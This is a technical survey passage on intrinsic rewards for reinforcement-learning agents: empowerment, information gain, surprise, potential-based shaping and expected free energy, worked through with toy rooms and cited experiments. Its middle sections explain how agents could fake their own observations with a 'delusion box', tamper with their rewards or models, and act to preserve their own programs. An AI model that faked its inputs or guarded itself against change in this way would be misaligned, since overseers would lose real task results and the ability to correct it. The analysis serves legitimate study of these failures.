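Empowerment depends on the agent's beliefs when part of the state is hidden. Wilson and colleagues placed a simulated agent at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and each arm is equally likely to hold the cheese. A third path leads to an arrow that points towards the cheese. Before seeing the arrow, the agent expects the same mixture of cheese and shock from either arm, so the arms count as one option and the path to the arrow as another. These two distinguishable options give it an empowerment of 1 bit. Once the agent has seen the arrow, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to 1.585 bits. After it enters either arm, its empowerment is zero because it can't leave.

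This reward fails the linearity test, as the entropy-based reward did. The agent has 1.585 bits of empowerment when it is certain which side the cheese is on, whichever side that is, but only 1 bit when it considers both sides equally likely.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploration increases empowerment, but their result depends on how they built the maze. In a standard software version, the agent also observes its own position, so the two arms look different from the start and its empowerment is already at its maximum before it sees the arrow. Knowing more about the state can't lower an agent's average empowerment, as Salge and colleagues explain, but it doesn't have to raise it. For example, an agent in the coin room can learn everything about the coin without gaining any control over it.

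### Being wrong about one's own control

An agent that is still learning how the world works has to calculate empowerment from its current model. Wilson and colleagues call this subjective empowerment, and call the value calculated from the true probabilities objective empowerment. The two can be very different. Suppose the agent in the lever room didn't know which lever lit which lamp, and considered all 24 possible arrangements equally likely. It would expect every lever to light each lamp with a probability of one quarter, so its subjective empowerment would be zero. Trying one lever would raise it to 1 bit, trying a second to 1.585 bits and trying a third to 2 bits. The objective value would be 2 bits throughout. If the levers were disconnected but the agent was sure that each lit a different, known lamp, its subjective empowerment would be 2 bits and its objective empowerment would be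 zero.

If the agent initially estimates that all four rooms offer zero empowerment, it has no reason to choose the lever room and may never touch a lever. Gregor and colleagues argue that an agent should aim for states where it expects to have the most control after learning. To do that, it has to plan for how its model will change, as an agent that seeks information does. VIC doesn't do this reliably, because when the agent reaches a new state, the network that identifies the agent's options hasn't yet learned to recognise them there. The reward is therefore low, and the agent learns to stay away.

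One remedy is to also reward learning. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) combines empowerment with information gain, by adding or multiplying them, because information gain improves the model that an agent needs to compute its empowerment. In the lever example, the product is zero at the start, when the agent believes it has no control, and zero again when it has nothing left to learn. The sum rewards the agent for trying the levers and continues to reward it for the control it has gained.

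Empowerment might encourage exploration even when agents aren't given an accurate model in advance, but the evidence is limited. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that earlier work had provided such a model. It compared rewards inspired by empowerment and by information gain, and found "some promising evidence" that the empowerment reward also led agents to explore. Both rewards were approximations, so the results may not apply to the exact versions.

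*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) identifies a more general conflict, between an agent's empowerment and its plasticity. Plasticity is how much the agent's observations can influence its actions, which is the same as the environment's empowerment over the agent. An agent needs plasticity to learn, but the paper proves that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, so a designer may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

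### Rewarding growth in empowerment

Some variants reward an agent for gaining empowerment instead of having it. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) values a plan by how much it would raise the agent's empowerment. In its example, an agent in a grid can pick up a key. If the key doubled the number of places the agent could reach, picking it up would be worth 1 bit. Mohamed and Rezende similarly suggest using the difference in empowerment between successive states to guide an agent's planning.

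In the four-room building, a reward for the change in empowerment gives the agent 2 bits when it enters the lever room, nothing while it stays, and −2 bits when it leaves. Gains and losses cancel, so over ten blocks the undiscounted total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. An agent rewarded for its level of empowerment would spend all ten blocks in the lever room, while one rewarded only for the change could spend the first nine anywhere, as long as it chose the lever room for the last.

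## What each objective makes an agent pursue

The table compares the four rooms under each objective. Where it gives two numbers, they are the expected reward per step at the start and after long experience. Task reward is in units of pay, and the other three are in bits.

| Room | Surprise | Information gain | Empowerment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise room | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin room | 1, then 0.469 | 0.531, then almost 0 | 0 | 0 |
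| Lever room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pay room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Choice at the start** | Noise room | Coin room | Lever room | Pay room |
| **Choice later** | Noise room | Almost indifferent | Lever room | Pay room |

Agents with these four objectives would each enter a different room first. An observer who knew these were the only possible objectives could identify each agent from that choice. Later, only the information seeker has no clear favourite room.

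Once an information seeker has nothing left to learn, its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties between actions. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) simulated agents in a 10-by-10 maze with one dispenser, which gave out 100 units on 75% of the steps an agent spent there. The three agents in the table below were not rewarded for collecting these units. One sought information gain and one sought surprise. The third had a reward of minus the probability of each observation, which also favours improbable events but can never exceed zero. Aslanides gave them two kinds of model, one in which the agent knew everything except the dispenser's location and one in which it had to learn about every tile separately. The table shows the mean percentage of reachable tiles visited in 200 steps over 50 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

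| Reward | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 (20.6) | 98.8 (0.9) |
| Minus the observation's probability | 66.2 (27.4) | 86.9 (7.8) |
| Surprise | 65.9 (29.6) | 72.7 (10.0) |

When only the dispenser's location was unknown, an agent that found it had nothing else to learn. The information seeker then wandered at random. The other two agents stayed on the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only thing in the maze they still couldn't predict. To an observer, they would have appeared to be seeking the rewards. They collected more on average than an agent designed to maximise those rewards. Aslanides couldn't explain this result, which may reflect a fault in the planning software.

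When every tile was unknown, the information seeker could learn more by leaving the dispenser and exploring. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows one run in which it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had explored over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still learning from tiles it had already visited. How long an information seeker behaves differently from a random wanderer therefore depends on how much its model allows it to learn.

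### Curiosity and control in a dangerous grid

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in a grid where lava ends the episode, ice makes the agent slip at random, and walls block its way. The agent can turn left or right, or move forward. It starts in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava. Beyond the gap is a larger area, which it can reach by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

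Their first agent, the tabular agent, knows its position and direction and counts where each action has taken it. Its reward was one of the following:

- For novelty, minus the logarithm of the share of its time that it has spent in a state.
- For information gain, the average KL divergence from its current prediction of the next state to the prediction it would make after one more attempt.
- For empowerment, the channel capacity from its next action to its next state.

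They also tested the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. Each agent had 10,000 steps, with five runs per reward.

The information seeker discovered the most states, but it often slipped from the ice into the lava. The empowerment seeker stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of both rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death, because once it recognised places it couldn't control, it avoided them.

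The empowerment seeker behaves as it does because it looks only one step ahead. With three actions, its empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits in any state. It already reaches that maximum on a tile with open floor ahead, so it would gain nothing by going elsewhere.

The information seeker's deaths are harder to interpret. Mantiuk and colleagues say that it failed to recognise that experience can't remove the randomness of ice, but its reward for visiting ice does shrink. If a step on the ice led to either of two tiles with equal probability, the formula would give about 0.08 bits after two attempts and 0.006 bits after ten. The agent can learn almost nothing more about ordinary floor after a single attempt. It therefore has a reason to return to the ice several times, and it risks slipping into the lava each time.

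The second agent used DreamerV3, a program that learns a compact description of the state from images while it explores. Over a million steps, the results were similar, but combining the rewards helped less. The empowerment seeker explored the whole corner room this time but still didn't get through the gap.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in four simpler grids, with and without hazards and with and without random changes. They tested the agents on new layouts where only task reward counted. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, and empowerment worked best in random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone. During training in predictable grids, agents rewarded for empowerment settled in open areas far from walls and lava. In random grids they kept moving, because staying put no longer preserved their options.

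In grids where walls moved at random, the Dreamer information seeker stayed near the start, watched the walls, and seldom reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate learnable uncertainty from noise. For this agent, the way they estimated information gain is enough to explain the behavior. Its reward was how far the state description it formed after seeing the image diverged from the one it had predicted. This measures information about the current state, not about the world's rules, so every new symbol in the noise room would also produce reward. The result therefore shows a problem with this estimate, but is only weak evidence about agents that seek information about rules.

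The novelty reward had a similar fault. It counted visits to learned descriptions of states, and these descriptions kept changing slightly as the model trained, so the agent could keep finding states that counted as new without going anywhere new.

### The delusion box

So far, the agents could change what they saw only by acting on the world. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered agents that can rewrite their observations before receiving them. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program, d, for the box. The program turns the observation that the world produced, oᵉ, into the one that the agent receives:

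o = d(oᵉ)

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to suspect the box exists. Let P be the probability an agent assigns to the box existing. Ring and Orseau argue separately for each of four agents, and describe most of their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems.

The reward-seeking agent receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of its observation. It can program the box to report 1 at every step. Suppose it expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when

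P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists. If it could already get the maximum of 1 at every step, as in a pay room where no higher reward is available, it would have no reason to use the box.

The goal-seeking agent receives a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The reward halves in value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the evidence takes one, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. It must replace what it sees with a false picture of success, whereas the reward seeker can leave the rest of its observation intact.

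The prediction-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Prediction-error curiosity instead rewards an agent for predicting wrongly. A delusion box lets a prediction seeker produce the same observation forever and predict it perfectly. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will work out that a box exists before it has learned everything about the complicated world outside. Once it thinks a box more likely than not, it will use the box to block out that world, because observing the world would lead to more mistakes.

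The knowledge-seeking agent's reward is minus the combined prior weight of all the worlds that fit its history, so it tries to rule out as many worlds as it can. Using the box could rule out every world without one. But the box's output can't help the agent choose between the remaining worlds, because the agent wrote the program and knows what the output will be. To learn more, it has to let real observations through, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently. Their argument is for an ideal version that already knows the true world, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

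In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained more simply that an agent can't fake new knowledge the way it can fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it would put into the world.

Ring and Orseau also considered what would happen if the environment could rewrite the agent's program. A reward seeker with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so under their assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. A prediction seeker has to observe the world to avoid danger, but observing it leads to prediction errors. The knowledge seeker also has a reason to protect its program, but survival alone gives it no reward.

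### A box that can produce noise

Ring and Orseau briefly mention a surprise-seeking agent, and say that it can't use the box to maximise its reward either. This is true of the box they describe, because if the agent knows the program, the output is at least as predictable as the observation that went in. For example, applying a known function to one of eight equally likely symbols leaves at most 3 bits of surprise, and less if the function maps different symbols to the same one.

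The conclusion changes if the box can generate random symbols. A box with eight equally likely symbols provides 3 bits of surprise at every step, as much as the noise room. With 1,024 equally likely symbols, it provides 10 bits. A surprise seeker would program the box to use as many symbols as its own sensors could distinguish and would never switch it off.

An agent with limited computing power could surprise itself without real randomness by writing and running a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone who can't reconstruct the calculation. Orseau's explanation assumes that an agent can predict everything it produces, which is true of ideal agents but not of real ones.

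Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker doesn't resist a random box either. Their argument assumes that every possible world is deterministic. In a random world, this agent has the same weakness as the entropy-seeking agent, because it gets more reward for less probable histories. A history of 20 symbols from an eight-symbol box has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, while a history of 20 tosses in the coin room typically has a probability of around 0.0007, so the agent prefers the box. Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser that this addiction to noise could be called self-delusion.

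Aslanides ran a close equivalent of this test by placing a tile that produced random observations next to the agent's starting point in a maze. The agents that sought improbable observations stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. The agent that sought information gain, the version Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013, explored the maze normally.

That agent should also resist a random delusion box, for the same reason that it ignores the noise room. If it didn't know how often each symbol came up, it might use the box until it found out. The result for knowledge seekers therefore holds for a random box only if knowledge means information about the world's rules, not the improbability of what the agent sees.

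A box that lets an agent choose any of 1,024 observations gives it 10 bits of empowerment over its observations. If the box were in only one room, an agent seeking empowerment would go there, but it wouldn't need to switch the box on, because its reward depends on what it could do. If the agent carried the box everywhere, every room would offer the same 10 bits, so it would have no reason to prefer one room over another. Measuring empowerment over the state of the outside world would avoid this, because the box changes only what the agent sees.

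### Defining the reward on the agent's model

The reward seeker and the goal seeker fall for the box because their rewards depend on what they observe. Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) was to define the reward on the agent's learned model of the world. The agent first learns a model from its actions and observations. It then looks in the model for whatever its designers told it to care about, and averages the reward over the possible states z:

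u(h) = Σ P(z | h, model) u(z)

A designer might want the objective "1 if John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent would have to find a variable in its model that represented John Smith's health, and a photograph of him looking healthy would matter only as evidence of his health.

This reward is linear in the agent's beliefs, so by the test in the first section it is an ordinary reward on world states, averaged over states the agent can't see.

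Hibbard tested the idea on a small world with three hidden on-off variables. They run through a fixed cycle of seven combinations, except that one variable has a 1% chance at each step of taking the wrong value. The agent can observe two of the variables and receives a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also replace both observations with values of its choice, which gives it a simple delusion box.

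Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model won't use the box. The agent scores best when it is nearly certain of the unseen variable, and it needs real observations to stay certain. If it faked them, occasional errors would accumulate unnoticed, and its guesses would fall towards 50% accuracy. It avoids the box because information helps it get something else, which is also why the agent in the tiger puzzle listens at the doors.

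That protection disappears if the agent no longer needs information. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, and would place no extra value on real observations. The proposal also fails if nothing in the learned model matches the designer's description. Hibbard (2013) concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

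### Control over the beliefs themselves

When an agent's reward depends on its model, the model becomes another thing the agent might interfere with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of cause and effect to analyse when an agent would have a reason to interfere. An agent can have an instrumental goal of changing something only if the diagram contains a chain of causes leading from the agent's actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain makes the goal possible but not certain.

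In one example, an agent receives reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time, and it can attach fake pictures of diamonds to its own view. A reward based on the latest image would encourage it to do that. A belief-based reward instead takes the agent's belief as input. The agent sees the real diamonds before it can fake any, and it can later clear the fakes from its view, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict future images.

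A reward defined on an agent's beliefs can fail if further training changes how the model stores them. For example, an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) before the training and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards. A reward function that still read the first number as the probability of state 1 would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

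How an agent responds depends on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues compare two designs, both of which score future events with the agent's present model:

- An agent of the first kind takes into account that its future self will act on a changed model. It may therefore try to preserve the present model, or to make sure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function.
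- An agent of the second kind plans as if it will always act on its present model. It has no reason to preserve the model or to alter it.

The result for the second design requires that the reward function stay fixed, that the model affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the agent not treat its future models as evidence about the world. Even then, the reward function has to interpret beliefs correctly, or the agent could gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task. Such an agent would also have no incentive to protect its model from damage.

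Scoring the future with the present model is very important when an agent is rewarded for certainty. Suppose an agent is rewarded for being sure of the coin's bias and can edit its own memory. If the edited belief determined the reward, the agent could write "certainly biased towards heads" and receive the full reward without tossing the coin. The edit provides no evidence according to the agent's present model, so the agent would still have to visit the coin room.

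An agent rewarded for gaining information might prefer to forget. After a block in the coin room, it has almost nothing left to learn, but if it erased what it knew, it could earn nearly 1 bit by learning it again. Subtracting the uncertainty that the agent created would remove this incentive, as it would for moving the tiger. Scoring with the agent's present model would also remove it, because that model already includes the coin's bias.

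Everitt and colleagues leave goals that arise from intrinsic rewards to future work, and their solution doesn't work for all of them. It suits an agent that stores its belief about the coin separately from the rule for updating that belief, because the rule can stay fixed while the belief changes. But an agent rewarded for learning progress may store everything it knows in the weights of one neural network. Its reward comes from comparing the old network with the new one, so if a designer held the network fixed, there would be no progress to reward.

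## When a reward on beliefs can be rewritten as an ordinary reward

The linearity test, which entropy-based rewards fail, keeps the states and actions fixed. If an observer may also redefine the states, add actions or change when rewards are given, many rewards on beliefs lead to the same behaviour as some ordinary reward. The observer then can't tell from any amount of behaviour which of the two rewards the agent has. Each rewriting has its own conditions, and when they don't hold, the two rewards lead to different choices.

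### Rewards on histories

The most general rewriting puts the agent's whole past into the state. An agent that starts with a known prior and always updates by the same rule can have only one belief after any given series of actions and observations, so a reward on that belief is also a reward on the series. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses this fact to treat all intrinsic rewards alike. It models learning as movement through a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, whose states combine the agent's physical situation with everything it has seen and done. A curiosity bonus is then a reward for reaching certain states.

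Twenty tosses in the coin room can produce over a million different sequences, but the agent's belief depends only on which side is ahead and by how much. A reward of 1 minus the entropy is 0 when heads and tails are level, 0.531 when one side leads by one, and 0.905 when it leads by two. An observer who counted heads and tails could therefore describe the agent as preferring one side to be ahead, without mentioning its beliefs.

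That description works for only one prior. If the agent had begun 99% sure that the coin favoured heads, a lead of two for tails would leave it 55% sure, and the same formula would give a reward of 0.007. The reward on beliefs uses one formula for both agents, but each prior needs its own reward on histories.

Rewards on histories are also too flexible to help an observer much. An observer can take any record of behaviour and define a reward for taking, after each history, the action the agent actually took. This reward fits the record perfectly but predicts nothing about histories that haven't occurred yet. An observer who allows rewards on histories therefore needs a reason to prefer simple ones, and a reward for certainty about the coin is much simpler than a list of reward values for a million sequences.

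### Payment for falling entropy

Suppose an agent's reward at each step is the fall in the entropy of its belief, and write Hₜ for the entropy after t steps. Without discounting, the total over T steps is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

This is a telescoping sum, in which each entropy between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The prior fixes H₀, so the agent acts as if it received a single reward at the end, which is larger the less uncertain the agent is.

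Such an agent has no reason to learn early. It could wait until the last of ten blocks to visit the coin room and lose almost nothing, and an observer would see no evidence during the first nine blocks that it wanted information.

The same is true on average for an agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise, provided its model is correct and the unknown never changes. In the tiger puzzle, the sum telescopes only if the reward also subtracts the uncertainty the agent creates by moving the tiger.

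Discounting makes the agent hurry. If a reward t steps away counts for gᵗ of its value, H₁ appears with a weight of −1 in the first step's reward and +g in the second's, which leaves −(1 − g)H₁. The same happens to every later entropy, with an extra factor of g for each step. For an agent that continues forever,

Σ gᵗ (Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁) = H₀ − (1 − g) Σ gᵗ Hₜ₊₁

with both sums starting at t = 0. The agent acts as if it paid a small running charge on whatever uncertainty it still has. With g = 0.99, the charge is 0.01 per bit per step.

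An agent with this discount that goes straight to the coin room can expect a discounted total of 0.99 bits. If it spends one block elsewhere first, the total drops to 0.81. Suppose the agent also values pay, and the pay room gives it w per step in the same units. By spending a block in the coin room instead of the pay room, it gives up 18.2w in discounted pay and gains 0.99, so it will visit the coin room immediately if w is below about 0.054 and never if w is higher. Waiting shrinks the loss and the gain by the same factor, so delaying the visit is never the best choice. An observer who could vary the pay could use this threshold to measure how much the agent values a bit.

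### Bonuses that leave no trace

A slightly different bonus, Hₜ − gHₜ₊₁ at each step, has no effect on the best policy. In the discounted sum, every term except H₀ cancels, so the total is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that learns the coin's bias in the first step receives 1 bit at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that never learns anything receives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 bits at every step, which also adds up to 1 bit after discounting.

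This is an example of potential-based shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that, for any function Φ of the state, called the potential, adding gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ doesn't change which policies are optimal. It also proved that no other added reward preserves the optimal policies in every world, except one that rescales the original reward.

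Lidayan and colleagues extended both results to potentials that depend on the agent's history, such as the negative entropy of its belief. An agent with a potential-based curiosity bonus therefore has the same optimal behaviour in every world as an agent with no curiosity, so no test of that behaviour could tell them apart. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes potential-based intrinsic motivation, a method for converting an existing intrinsic reward into a potential-based one.

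The cancellation can fail when the task ends after a fixed number of steps. After T steps the total bonus is H₀ − gᵀH_T, and with g = 0.99 and T = 20, each bit of uncertainty left at the end reduces this total by 0.82. The bonus then affects behaviour unless the final potential is the same whatever the agent does. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a reward for falling entropy is potential-based when g = 1, but over a fixed number of steps it still rewards the agent for being certain at the end, which can change the best policy.

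One remedy is to cancel all the earlier bonuses at the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns in one episode is still valuable after the episode ends. They prefer bounded potentials that never fall, such as the number of different levers an agent has tried. After enough training, such a potential can hardly rise any further, so it can't favour one policy much over another. They give information gain as a natural example, but certainty can fall, as it does when tails follows heads in the coin room.

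A bonus that doesn't change which policy is best can still affect how an agent learns it. In MountainCar, the car has to climb the slope opposite the goal to build speed. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded agents for their distance from the bottom of the valley, the agents learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as a potential fixed this but didn't speed up learning. With a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, agents learned to reach the goal sooner and still ended up with good policies.

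### Paying for a guess

Having the agent guess about the state can also turn a reward on beliefs into an ordinary one. In the POMDP with information rewards, a framework that Spaan and colleagues proposed, the agent makes such a guess alongside each normal action. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the guess affects neither the state nor the observations. The reward for the guess is an ordinary reward because it depends only on the guess and the true state.

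Suppose the agent in the coin room receives 1 for correctly guessing which side the coin favours and 0 otherwise. It can expect 0.5 before the first toss and 0.9 after it. The agent therefore has a reason to watch the coin, although its reward never mentions belief. More generally, if guess i pays αᵢ(s) in state s, the best guess is worth

ρ(b) = maxᵢ Σₛ b(s) αᵢ(s)

This function is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph consists of straight pieces that together curve upwards. The rewriting also works in reverse. For any reward on beliefs with this shape, adding a guess for each straight piece gives an ordinary reward that produces the same normal actions.

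Entropy is a smooth curve, but Molloy notes that piecewise-linear functions can approximate it as closely as one likes. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) bounds the error from replacing entropy with a simple prediction reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It concludes that research on visual attention, question answering and sensor placement, which often uses such rewards, solves the same problem as research on information gain, or a close approximation of it.

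A close approximation can still lead to different choices. After one toss lands heads, the agent guesses that the coin favours heads and is right 90% of the time. A second toss can't improve that accuracy, because even if it lands tails, the agent is only back at 50:50 and has no reason to change its guess. One more toss would therefore be worth nothing to an agent about to make its final guess, but worth 0.211 bits to an agent rewarded for certainty. Two more tosses would be worth something to both, since they would raise the guesser's accuracy to 97.2%. An observer could thus tell the agents apart by selling tosses one at a time, but might not be able to by selling them only in pairs.

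The rewriting works only if the agent can't see its rewards, because a single reward would reveal the coin's bias. It also makes planning harder, because the agent now chooses a room and a guess together, and four rooms and two guesses make eight pairs. Satsangi and colleagues avoid most of this extra planning by exploiting the fact that guesses affect only the reward.

An observer who sees only which rooms the agent enters can't tell whether it is rewarded for being certain about something or for privately guessing it correctly. If the agent has to press a button to make its guess, the observer can tell the difference, because an agent rewarded only for certainty has no reason to press it.

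Rewarding an agent for its guesses about the state can't reproduce a reward for uncertainty. As Molloy explains, most rewards for uncertainty are concave (they curve downwards), while choosing the best of several guesses always gives a function that curves upwards. A concave reward would require an opponent who shares the agent's belief, guesses the state, and takes the winnings from the agent. This fits the privacy problems in which such rewards arise, because someone in them is trying to guess the state.

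### Information as the value of a decision

Economists have worked out exactly which measures of information correspond to the value of making some decision better. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define a decision problem as a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each state. Suppose news moves someone's belief from q to p. Its value is the expected payoff of the action that is best under p, minus the expected payoff of the action that was best under q, with both averages taken using p. A measure of information is valid, in their terminology, if it equals this value in some decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties:

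- News that doesn't change the belief contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- The expected total from two pieces of news doesn't depend on which comes first.

Bayesian surprise has all three. In its decision problem, a forecaster reports a probability for each possible state and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. This reward is called the log score, and the best report is always the forecaster's honest belief. Before the first toss, the forecaster's expected score is −1 bit. After heads, it rises to −0.469 bits, a gain of 0.531 bits.

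Bayesian surprise measures how much the forecaster gains in expected score by updating on a toss, even when the toss makes the forecaster's prospects worse. If the second toss lands tails, the forecaster's belief returns to 50:50 and the expected score drops back to −1. But someone who ignored the toss and kept reporting 0.9 and 0.1 could now expect only −1.737. The difference, 0.737 bits, is exactly the Bayesian surprise of that toss.

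Frankel and Kamenica also define the cost of uncertainty as the payoff a decision-maker loses on average by not knowing the state. Any concave function that is zero at certainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem. If a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty come from the same decision problem, the expected information equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Bayesian surprise and entropy are one such pair.

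This gives the running penalty on uncertainty a concrete meaning. An agent rewarded for reducing the entropy of its beliefs, with a discount of 0.99, acts like a forecaster who must report the state once, with a 1% chance after each step that the report is due. That forecaster has an ordinary reward. So, on this account, what looks like curiosity could be preparation for a report that might be due at any time.

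With two possible states, one can also build the forecaster's problem from simple bets, each worth accepting only if the probability of one state exceeds some threshold r. Frankel and Kamenica show that giving each threshold a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)) produces entropy. A bet with a threshold of 0.99 then counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. An agent that faced mostly bets with thresholds near 0.5 would soon gain little from further evidence, whereas the entropy-based agent still gains a lot from going from nearly certain to certain.

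Frankel and Kamenica's result doesn't show that an agent faces any such decision problem. Matching entropy also requires unlimited losses, because a forecaster who gives the true state a probability of zero receives a payoff of minus infinity. They point out that no decision problem with finite payoffs has entropy as its cost of uncertainty. A real animal's losses are limited, so its decision problem could have a cost of uncertainty that approximates entropy but doesn't match it exactly.

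Some plausible measures aren't valid. Suppose an agent's reward is the distance its belief moves, measured as the change in its probability that the coin favours heads. If it reads the coin's bias from a label, its belief moves by 0.5. If it tosses the coin once before reading the label, its belief moves by 0.4 and then by 0.18 on average, for a total of 0.58. The toss adds no information beyond what's on the label, but the agent gets more reward by learning in two steps. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no measure of distance between beliefs is valid, and that valid measures are the only rewards an agent can never increase by delaying information. So an agent that gave up reward to receive its information in parts would not be acting like any forecaster.

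### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action as ways of minimising a quantity called free energy. An agent chooses actions by their expected free energy, which in a common form is

G = −(average of ln P(o | C)) − expected information gain

P(o | C) is a probability distribution that gives higher probability to observations the agent prefers more. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest G, so it seeks both preferred observations and information about hidden states.

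Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that in some problems this is the same as maximising ordinary reward plus expected information gain, with the information multiplied by a weight of 1. They measure information in nats, which use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Their basic proof covers problems in which an agent makes as many observations as it likes and then commits to one final action, as in a version of the tiger puzzle that ends when the agent opens a door. The value of each choice is

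V(observe) = −cost + information gain + average value of the best next choice

V(commit) = expected reward

The proof assumes a limited number of steps, no discounting, and a hidden state that stays the same while the agent observes it. A second proof covers agents that also move, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. It would cover scanning a machine for a fault, but not a test that damages the part being tested.

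Under the conditions of the basic proof, the information gains telescope, so the total information reward is the initial entropy minus the entropy when the agent commits. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore acts as if it received an ordinary reward plus the log score of a forecast of the hidden state, which it must submit with its final choice.

This helps explain Cooper and Velasquez's results. In the tiger puzzle, the agent can earn at most 0.693 in total from information, which is tiny compared with the penalty of 100 for opening the wrong door. It succeeded in 99.5% of games, the same as an agent that planned for reward alone. In a similar puzzle with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, the information reward was much larger relative to the reward for choosing correctly. The agent made 5.6 observations on average, compared with 3.2 for the reward-only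 planner. It chose correctly more often (97.1% against 90.5%), but earned less after subtracting the penalty for observations (0.39 against 0.49).

The information reward helped most in larger problems where agents could plan only a few steps ahead. In Tileworld, an agent uses noisy scans to find a target hidden in a grid. With 64 cells and planning limited to two steps, the agent with the information reward found the target 66.5% of the time, and the reward-only planner found it 2.5% of the time. One scan barely narrows down 64 possibilities, so a planner with such a short horizon won't start scanning unless it is rewarded for the information. With 36 cells, the two agents did about equally well.

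In RockSample, an agent moves around a grid and checks which rocks are valuable before collecting them. On a 7-by-7 grid with eight rocks, the agent with a weight of 1 averaged 19.57 points, compared with 11.75 for the reward-only planner. A weight of 5 raised the average to 20.82. In the largest version, with 11 rocks, a weight of 1 made no difference.

The extra scanning in Tileworld might come from a reward for information, or from an ordinary reward and a planner that looks further ahead, so an observer could easily misread it. The ±1 puzzle separates the two explanations better, because there the agent kept observing after this had stopped being worthwhile.

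### Where the weight of 1 comes from

Cooper and Velasquez present the weight as derived rather than chosen, because their theory expresses both reward and information in nats. But in their experiments they insert the task's rewards directly, and those have no natural unit. If we divide every reward and cost in the tiger puzzle by 100, the best policies for the ordinary problem stay the same, but a weight of 1 on information has the effect that a weight of 100 had before. This matters because, in their own comparison on the original puzzle, a weight of 100 lowered the average reward from 5.02 to 4.13.

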